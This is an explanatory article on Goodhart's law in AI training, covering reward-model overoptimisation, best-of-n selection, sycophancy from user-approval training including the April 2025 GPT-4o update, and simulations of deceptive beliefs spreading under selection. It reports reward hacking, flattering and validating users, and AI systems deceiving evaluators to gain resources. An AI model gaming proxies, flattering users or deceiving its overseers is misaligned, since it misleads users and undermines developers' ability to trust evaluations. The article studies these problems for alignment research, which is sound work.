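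The experiment supports the formula more than the theory behind it. In the theory, rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, and in the experiment they scored answers to prompts that were not in their training data. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, with longer tails among the poor answers. They imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to existing answers with high proxy scores, but did not train a language model on the scores. They also used the gold reward to find the best n, which a developer usually can't do.

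The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. Its limit levels off once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), and considering more answers doesn't hurt a selector who makes the best use of the data. The decline must come from the particular errors of real reward models.

### Error tails

Overoptimisation is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An imperfect proxy isn't enough to cause it, since in the linear normal case lower validity only slows the gain. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount still ranks the answers perfectly.

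Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe exactly when best-of-n declines. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers that score higher than a share u of all answers to the prompt. The quality of the best-of-n answer is then:

average quality = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

As n grows, the weights shift towards the top scores. At n = 64, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1 per cent. Quality can fall as n rises only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-n curve does too. The correlation over the whole pool is weak evidence of whether Q falls.

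One possible cause is a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. The proxy score is the true quality plus an unrelated error with a scale of 1. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is good when the errors are normal, Laplace (with tails that shrink exponentially) or Student-t with three degrees of freedom (with tails that shrink much more slowly).

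| Proxy score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A bad answer needs an error one unit larger than a good answer does to get the same score. If errors follow a normal distribution, the larger error becomes ever less likely relative to the smaller one as scores rise, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, the larger error is less likely by the same factor at every score. If errors have a heavy tail, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of the answer's quality.

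Gui and colleagues prove this pattern for true quality within fixed bounds. With heavy-tailed errors, the quality of the best-of-n answer eventually falls back to that of a random answer as n grows. Whether quality declines at all depends on the tail of the error, while a higher correlation delays the decline and makes it milder. In simulations with up to 512 answers, normal errors never caused a decline, but Student-t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom caused one at all six correlations tested. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the target's, the correlation between proxy and target becomes negative among the top scores.

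A limit on KL divergence doesn't solve this problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model's average proxy score can rise without limit with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. For example, if the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that produces such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. With a normally distributed proxy, a rise of one standard deviation requires at least 0.5 nats.

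Reward models don't seem to have heavy tails, however. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found that the scores of ordinary answers were roughly normal. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They didn't search every possible text, but their results suggest that the decline Gao and colleagues found has another cause. Their theory predicts no decline if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality.

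### Correlations that fail at the top

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways in which Goodhart's law operates into four kinds, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise:

- *Regressional:* the proxy correlates only imperfectly with the target, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets tall players, not the best ones.
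- *Extremal:* strong selection reaches candidates unlike those for which the correlation held.
- *Causal:* the proxy and the target correlate without the proxy causing the target, so raising the proxy may do nothing for the target.
- *Adversarial:* someone games the proxy.

The response rule covers regressional effects when the relationship is linear and the variables are normally distributed. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes these effects as a correlation that weakens in the tails. With normal distributions, this weakening is just the range restriction seen in hiring.

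Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline they observed to extremal effects. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The researchers did not expect adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of extremal failure. A model produces three different answers:

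| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy has a validity of 0.88, far above the moderate range, because the trick answer is rare. A random answer has an average quality of 0.74, and best-of-4 raises this to 0.84. With more draws, the trick answer is more likely to appear, and the proxy ranks it first whenever it does. From best-of-19 onwards, average quality is below that of a random answer, and at best-of-100 it is 0.47.

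Stricter selection can lower average quality even when the proxy's errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality, if the errors are larger for some answers than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the mean, but adds an error to all others. If that error has a standard deviation of 2, the validity is 0.52. Keeping the top 37 per cent of answers by proxy score gives an average quality of 0.74, but keeping the top 3 per cent gives only 0.31, because most of those answers are mediocre and have large positive errors.

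(Kwa and colleagues put the limit under ever stricter selection at 0, but it should be 1. Among the mediocre answers, normal errors still favour the better ones, so quality slowly recovers after its low point. The fall followed by a recovery is one of several curve shapes that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists from earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues.)

Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random if the proxy's errors are largest for the poorest answers, even when those errors are normally distributed. In one of their simulations, performance clearly declined although the proxy ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also analyses errors that depend on the target, and classifies the effect by its strength.

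### How often best-of-n fails in practice

Gui and colleagues looked for declines using tasks with checkable answers, so their true target was correctness rather than another model's rating. They tested 13 reward models on five public benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, with 32 answers per prompt.

In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at best-of-32. With three others, accuracy fell as soon as there was a second answer to choose from. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, which has 340 billion parameters, so a reward model's size alone doesn't prevent this decline.

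In another experiment, a language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward model Tulu was given both the question and the answer, accuracy did not clearly decline as it picked from more answers. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked when it picked the best of 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. The changed input format may have caused this fall, rather than the missing question, because accuracy did not clearly fall when the input kept its usual format with the question masked.

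Overoptimisation looks rarer in these results than in Gao and colleagues' curves, but these experiments used much less selection. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, while Gao and colleagues went up to 10. The experiments also used different tasks and reward models, so they don't show whether newer reward models are more robust.

### Staying close to the base policy

The most common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence from the base policy. This is meant to keep the model's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores should be most reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. The model moved less far from the base policy, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was no higher than without a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their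 training settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition of a proxy doesn't restrict the correlation in other situations, so it includes proxies that work for ordinary behaviour but fail for extreme behaviour.

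In one example, a few self-driving cars help to manage traffic. The proxy is average speed, and the true target is commuting time. Under normal driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A program trained only to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on average but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

They measure the distance from the base policy by the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²):

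χ² = average of (probability under the new policy / probability under the base policy) − 1

The average runs over the new policy's behaviour. If gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

This holds because the proxy equals r times the target plus a remainder that doesn't correlate with the target. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a change of policy can shift its average by at most that standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the target.

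For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With a normally distributed proxy and r = 0.5, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.13 standard deviations at n = 2, 0.02 at n = 5, and nothing from n = 6 onward. Selection may still work well at these larger values of n, as it does in the linear normal case, but the correlation alone isn't enough to show that it will.

Chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does, because it grows with the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the base policy's, instead of with the logarithm of that ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment again used a large reward model as the true target. The base policy scored 16.37, and the trained policy scored 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties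 is small compared with the variation between runs, and they used the true reward to pick the best strength for each penalty.

What the penalty compares matters more in tasks with many steps. A program that controlled insulin doses could stay close to the base policy in each decision and still let patients' blood sugar drift far from the healthy range. In this task, penalizing differences in individual decisions did not improve on the base policy, but penalizing differences in how often the program reached each state, or each combination of state and action, did. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

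A model can lose accuracy even when its logged KL divergence is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained on legal questions, whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent early in training while its proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. A divergence of 0.007 nats between whole answers could lower accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, so the logged figure is probably an average per *token* (a word or part of a word). The divergence over a long answer would then be much larger. The loss of accuracy is well supported, since on a larger set of 320 questions the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

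### Ensembles, pessimistic scores and caps

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends such *ensembles* as a practical way to estimate how uncertain a reward is. Averaging the scores reduces errors that differ between the models, but reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors that averaging can't remove. The paper cites earlier work by Coste and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation in some settings, and by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

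A *pessimistic* rule lowers an answer's score more when the score is more uncertain, for example when the reward models in an ensemble give more widely differing scores. If every score is equally uncertain, the ranking doesn't change. The rule helps when errors are larger for some answers than for others, as in Kwa and colleagues' example, but only if the uncertainty estimate identifies those answers. It won't identify a trick answer to which all the reward models give similarly high scores.

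In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic rule designed to keep quality from falling as more answers are sampled. In 2026, Hsu and colleagues proposed a method that becomes more or less pessimistic depending on the tail of the reward scores. Gui and colleagues could not compare either one with their own method because the public data lacked the information needed, so it remains unclear which works best.

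The paper's method is to measure correctness on half of the prompts and, if the top-scoring answers there are worse than average, cap n at the value that worked best. The cap is then tested on the other half. In the six combinations where this happened, the cap improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. A softer version of best-of-n, which sometimes picks lower-ranked answers, gained the same amount. The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as the paper's measure of the top scores, so developers can get a useful warning from a standard statistic.

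The results of such a test may not hold for a larger n than it covers. If a reward model fails only for the top thousandth of answers, the failure can change the average accuracy of best-of-32 by at most about 3 percentage points, but that of best-of-1,000 by up to 63. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict the point at which further optimisation starts to lower the true target, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore limit how hard they optimise. They also consider it plausible that strong optimisation makes the true target fall by default. Gui and colleagues' 59 combinations without a failure don't contradict this, because best-of-32 is weak selection. They show that moderate selection on today's proxies usually stops short of that point when the answers can be checked.

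## Retraining language models on answers that a judge or users prefer

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so every batch of answers comes from the same distribution. Developers can also train the model on the answers a judge picks. The model then writes more answers like them, the judge picks the best of the new ones, and the cycle repeats. The judge may be a person, a reward model, another language model or an earlier copy of the same model. The changes accumulate as in selective breeding, so even a weak preference can change the model a great deal over many rounds.

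### One round of the loop

To predict how such a loop will change a trait, such as how often the model flatters the user, a developer can substitute that trait for the true target in the response rule, even if nobody meant to select for it. If the judge keeps the best two of six answers, selection intensity is about 0.95 for normally distributed scores. Validity is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait among the model's answers to the same prompt.

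Selection only decides which answers go into the training data. The response also depends on how closely the retrained model imitates them. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a formula that separates the two steps, which biologists call the *Price equation*:

change in average trait = covariance of weight and trait + average change in transmission

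An answer's weight is its share of the training data divided by its share of all the answers written. If the judge keeps two of six answers, those two each have a weight of 3 and the others 0. The average trait after selection is the average of weight times trait. Because the weights average 1, subtracting the original average leaves the covariance between weight and trait, which the response rule estimates as i × r × σ. The last term is the difference between the retrained model's average trait and that of the answers it was trained on, which is zero if the model imitates them perfectly.

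For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, σ is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that have it. If half the answers flatter the user, σ is 0.5. If nine in ten do, σ is 0.3. If all of them do, σ is zero and the judge has no variation in flattery to select on. A model trained only on its own answers has no process like the shuffling of genes to restore the lost variation.

### A direct test on two small models

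In a five-week project in 2026, a researcher tested whether the breeders' rule predicts what happens in such a loop, using the models Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first trained each model to have a value, either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge compared each one with an alternative answer, and the researcher retrained the model on the two the judge preferred most. The researcher then measured the value again on separate prompts.

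For gambling, the measure was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, the original model rated from 0 to 1 the retrained model's answers to three questions about its own coding habits. This score reflects how the retrained model describes its coding, which may differ from the code it writes.

The researcher calculated the *spread* of the value among the six answers (σ in the response rule) and the judge's *agreement* (r), which is the correlation between its preferences and the value. The researcher then predicted that the kept answers would differ from the average of all six by spread times agreement. This leaves out selection intensity, which is about 0.95 and so hardly changes the result. Over 367 rounds, the product explained 80 per cent of the variation in the actual differences.

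That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agreement comes from the same judgements that determined which answers the judge kept. It mainly shows that a straight line describes the judge's choices well. Predicting the retrained model is a harder test. Over 340 rounds, the average value of the kept answers predicted the model's next value with a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. So on average, the models moved roughly to the average value of the kept answers, and the transmission term was small.

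The researcher also forecast whole runs using only first-round measurements, by applying the rule repeatedly and holding the agreement constant. The mean error for the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. Errors grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Part of this accuracy probably comes from predicting the direction correctly, since many runs seem to have ended near one extreme or the other. The final values had a standard deviation of 0.37, and the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5.

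With random noise added to the forecasts, the simulated runs reversed direction an average of 1.22 times each, compared with 1.20 for the real runs. The real final values fell inside the simulation's 80 per cent ranges 89 per cent of the time, so the ranges were slightly too wide. The researcher had set the amount of noise using the errors in the same experiments, so a good match is weaker evidence than it would be for new runs.

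Two further experiments each changed one quantity. In one, the model's answers had become so alike that the value no longer moved. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the value began to move in the direction the judge preferred. In the other, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answers, which set the agreement to −1. A model that had developed a strong preference for gambling then moved back toward less risky choices. Each result comes from a single experiment.

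The project used short runs, two small models and two deliberately implanted values, and every round used simple training on the chosen answers. It is therefore unclear whether the forecasts would hold for reinforcement learning or for values that a model acquires in ordinary training.

### Drift in the judge's agreement

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in the judge's agreement during a run. Agreement depends on the answers being judged, and each round of training changes them. A judge that rewards careful reasoning might favour risky gambles while the answers recommending them happen to be better argued, but stop favouring them once the cautious answers are argued equally well. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this drift moved some models up the scale and others down, which a forecast that holds agreement at its first value can't predict.

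Developers of commercial chatbots face the same problem as breeders do when genetic correlations change under selection. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, human annotators ranked answers from recent conversations. The developers trained reward models on these rankings, then used the reward models to guide the training of the next version.

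The table shows how often reward models trained at different dates agreed with annotators on batches of comparisons collected in late 2024.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 73% | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| October | 72% | 72% | 56% | 56% |
| November | 73% | 74% | 73% | 62% |
| December | 74% | 74% | 75% | 74% |

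A reward model's accuracy was above 70 per cent on batches like those it had trained on, but usually below 60 per cent on the next batch. If scores and preferences are normally distributed, a fall in accuracy from 73 to 57 per cent means their correlation falls from 0.65 to about 0.22. When annotators chatted with the model instead of reading finished conversations, accuracy on later batches was only 50 to 55 per cent, close to chance. The product was changing as well as the model, so new features and topics of conversation may explain part of the decline.

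Retraining restored the accuracy each time, and using recent conversations also helped the chatbot. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. In a test on real users, the recent prompts led to 10.6 per cent more engagement among those who used the chatbot.

They also prioritized prompts for which the reward model's scores varied widely between answers. In terms of the response rule, this raises the spread available for selection. But this is the spread of the proxy, which can be wide because the reward model is erratic.

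Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, shows what can happen when developers optimise too hard for one judge's scores. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's answers above those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. Engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta then aimed to keep the win rate on the first reward model below 65 per cent and treated disagreement between the two models as a warning. The evidence for this limit is a single failure, and the limit protects engagement, which is itself a doubtful proxy for whether the chatbot is good for its users.

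A trait can also change without the judge seeing it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the model imitating emojis from earlier in the conversation. The reward model may also have selected for emojis indirectly, if they appeared alongside other features that it scored highly.

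### Simulated populations of models

Selection can also act on whole models when developers reuse the data, design or weights of those that test well. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates a population of models that reproduce according to their results on an alignment test. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value for the world and a signal that the test detects. Across beliefs, the true value and the signal are normally distributed with correlation ρ, which is the test's validity. Eicher calls a belief *deceptive* if its true value is negative but its test signal is positive.

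Before any selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is:

deceptive share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The formula has a geometric explanation. A belief's value depends on one normal variable, and its test signal depends on a mixture of that variable and an independent one. On a plot of the two variables, beliefs spread equally in all directions. Negative value and positive signal each take up half of the plot, and they overlap in a wedge whose angle has a cosine of ρ. At ρ = 0.8, the angle is 37 degrees, so the wedge contains about a tenth of all beliefs.

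Even with a test of validity 0.8, well above the moderate range, about 10 per cent of all beliefs pass the test and are harmful. Half of all beliefs pass, so about a fifth of those that pass are harmful. At ρ = 0.5, 17 per cent of all beliefs pass and are harmful, or a third of those that pass.

In the simplest simulation, models copy themselves exactly, and those with higher test scores reproduce more. With 50 runs per setting, the average final true value rose steadily from −0.03 at ρ = 0 to 0.40 at ρ = 1, while the final share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35 per cent to zero. At ρ = 0, that share had risen from 25 per cent at the start, so selecting on a worthless test made deceptive beliefs more common. Such a test removes harmless beliefs that score badly and keeps harmful ones that score well. The final test scores were about 0.4 at every ρ, so someone who saw only those scores couldn't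 have told a perfect test from a worthless one.

Selection strength mattered much less than ρ. Eicher varied β, which controls how strongly reproduction depends on the test score, from 1 to 15. Across that range, the average true value ended between 0.17 and 0.23, and the share of deceptive models ended between 19 and 21 per cent. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle faster. Exact copying produces no new models, so even very strong selection can only spread the ones present at the start.

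Eicher then drew the beliefs from a beneficial, a neutral and a harmful group. The beneficial and harmful groups had the same average test signal, and the neutral group's was lower. When 10 per cent of beliefs came from the harmful group, 32 per cent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The 32 per cent also counts harmful beliefs from the other groups that happened to pass, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10 per cent. When 30 per cent of beliefs came from the harmful group, the average true value at the end was about zero.

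The result for the harmful group follows largely from the assumptions. If a test gives harmful and beneficial beliefs the same average score, it can't separate them, and selection removes only the neutral beliefs. The simulation shows how a population behaves under such a test, but it gives no evidence that real tests have this flaw. It also treats beliefs as separate items whose effects add up, which is a strong simplification for a language model.

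Stronger selection raised test scores much further when Eicher let beliefs mutate between generations. At β = 15, scores reached 0.96 with mutation, compared with 0.70 without it. But with mutation, true value fell slightly, from −0.06 at β = 1 to −0.08 at β = 15.

Eicher also compared ways of improving the test. Raising ρ over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. On its own, changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Combining both measures with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and increased true value by 0.12. Eicher attributes this to the measures reinforcing one another, but did not test them in pairs, so it's unclear which combination is responsible.

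Harris proves a related result for a model in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. If deceiving the evaluators gets a system more computing power on top of what it gets through real ability, selection favours both deception and ability. The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of successors like itself. Without such conditions, even average fitness need not rise. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving a human judge, but developers would still need tasks that correlate with what people want.

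### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how user approval can mislead developers. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

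OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight, so the total reward works like a selection index. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

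An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal correlates with flattery at −0.2 and user ratings correlate with it at +0.3, while the two signals are unrelated and equally variable. If user ratings get half the weight of the main signal, the total reward correlates slightly negatively with flattery, at −0.04. A moderate change to equal weights raises the correlation to +0.07, so further training will now make the model more flattering.

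Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, as did those of the *A/B tests*, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

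The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because they measured much the same thing. Their results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much users used the product. If users reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in the test too. The expert testers' impressions were less precise, but their errors were more independent of the ratings.

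Within two days of the full release, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. On Sunday night it changed the standing instructions included in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and that future training would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, and to give expert testers' impressions more weight, even when A/B tests look good. Neither account shows how well these plans worked.

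OpenAI said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. We can't be sure from this episode that user ratings caused it, because the update included several changes and OpenAI published no experiment separating their effects.

### Later evidence on training for approval

Nie and colleagues found similar problems when they trained models to predict whether users would give an answer a thumbs-up. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying goodnight, so the models learned to favour flattery. Users rarely gave one to a clarifying question, so the models learned to favour long answers over questions that might have helped. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied users had seemed earlier in the conversation.

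Yet in a small study, predicted thumbs-ups and the main reward model gave similar results when comparing successive versions of the chatbot. A measure that ranks whole models well can still be inaccurate on individual answers, and training can exploit those errors. Nie and colleagues therefore used predicted thumbs-ups only as an extra score when selecting answers for the training data, not as a reward for reinforcement learning.

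Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically when training on preferences makes sycophancy worse. They assume that training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With k for the strength of training, the effect of weak training is approximately:

change in agreement = k × covariance of agreement and reward

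Here "agreement" means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The covariance is the correlation between agreement and reward multiplied by their standard deviations. This is the breeders' rule again, with k times the standard deviation of the reward in place of selection intensity. If the model never agrees with the mistake, agreement does not vary, so training cannot amplify it. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

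The correlation comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. In the usual model of preferences, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections only if the average log-odds of people choosing them is positive. Suppose that for nine tenths of the agreeing answers, people choose the answer over a correction 60 per cent of the time, but for the remaining tenth, which are offensive, they do so only 1 per cent of the time. People then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model gives agreeing answers a lower average reward.

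Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections. Best-of-n made answers more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The researchers had told the model whether to agree or correct, so the proportion could differ for answers it writes without that instruction.

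They also propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, set just high enough that training doesn't increase sycophancy. This requires a detector for such agreement. The detector would be another proxy, and training could exploit its mistakes. They have not tested the method in a full training run.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) questions how much of the problem comes from human preferences. The researchers used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets validated the user's claims. The margin below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

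| Dataset | Who chose the answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers taking the user's role | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points |

The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. But for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The choice of judges and the instructions they receive can therefore change the sign of the correlation.

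Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, but a weak preference can still matter when retraining is repeated. If preferences and agreeableness are normally distributed and ties are ignored, the two larger margins correspond to correlations of about 0.17 and 0.13. At a correlation of 0.15 and a selection intensity of 1, each round would increase agreeableness by 0.15 standard deviations. Seven rounds would add about one standard deviation if the spread and the correlation stayed the same.

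They also tested language models as judges. They searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each one. A small model trained for 1,000 steps under the emphasised instructions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained under the suppressed instructions. With randomly chosen values, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the 2.95-point increase shows what can happen with badly chosen instructions rather than typical ones.

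Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points, a larger increase that required no training. OpenAI had similarly reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it generally did.

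## Choosing training data, models and code by benchmark score

Developers have to choose among candidate collections of training text, finished models or pieces of code. They usually choose by *benchmark* score, the result on a fixed set of test problems. The true target may be the performance of a model that is too expensive to train twice, or how useful code is to the people who maintain it.

### Small training runs as proxies for large ones

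Training a large language model on every candidate corpus (collection of text) would cost too much. Developers therefore train a small model on each corpus and assume that the best corpus for the small models will also be best for the large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, tested this assumption by training models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with three random seeds for each combination. The true target for each corpus was the average score of its three 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For every pair of corpora, the researchers checked whether the one that was better for the small models was also better for the largest models.

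Scores from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80 per cent of pairs. Training the smaller model takes about 2 per cent as much compute, because it has fewer parameters and is trained on less text. If scores at the two sizes are jointly normal, 80 per cent accuracy corresponds to a validity of 0.81, which is above the moderate range. Choosing the best of 25 corpora by small-model score would then achieve 81 per cent of the gain from a perfect forecast. Many of the wrongly ranked pairs are nearly tied, so choosing the worse corpus in those pairs makes little difference to performance.

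Prediction accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used for the small runs. It also depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were barely better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the largest models.

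Small models were often better proxies when they were scored by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of the share of questions they answered correctly. A small model gets most hard questions wrong whatever text it was trained on, so its accuracy barely distinguishes one corpus from another. The probability can still rise before the model starts answering correctly. With this kind of measure, runs using 0.01 per cent of the large run's compute ranked more than 80 per cent of pairs of corpora correctly on several benchmarks, including two programming tests. At larger sizes, accuracy predicted as well as these measures did, and often better.

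The same change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks. Small runs could predict those only when the researchers also changed the target from the large model's accuracy to the probability it gives the correct answer. The new target is easier to predict, but it is useful to a developer who cares about correct answers only if models that score higher on it also tend to be more accurate.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to each corpus's results at several model sizes and extrapolating it to the largest size. None led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same amount of compute. In principle, extrapolation can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at a single size cannot. The measured curves often crossed, but noise between training runs made it hard to tell which crossings were real.

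Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, got more information from the smallest models by testing how well they predicted each token of a worked solution. A model too weak to solve a problem may still predict tokens in its solution. One measure was how often the actual next token was among the model's five likeliest, with more weight on common tokens. With 4-million-parameter models, this measure ranked over 85 per cent of the corpus pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the large run's computing power. Scoring small models by their own benchmark answers needed about 10,000 times as much computing power for similar accuracy.

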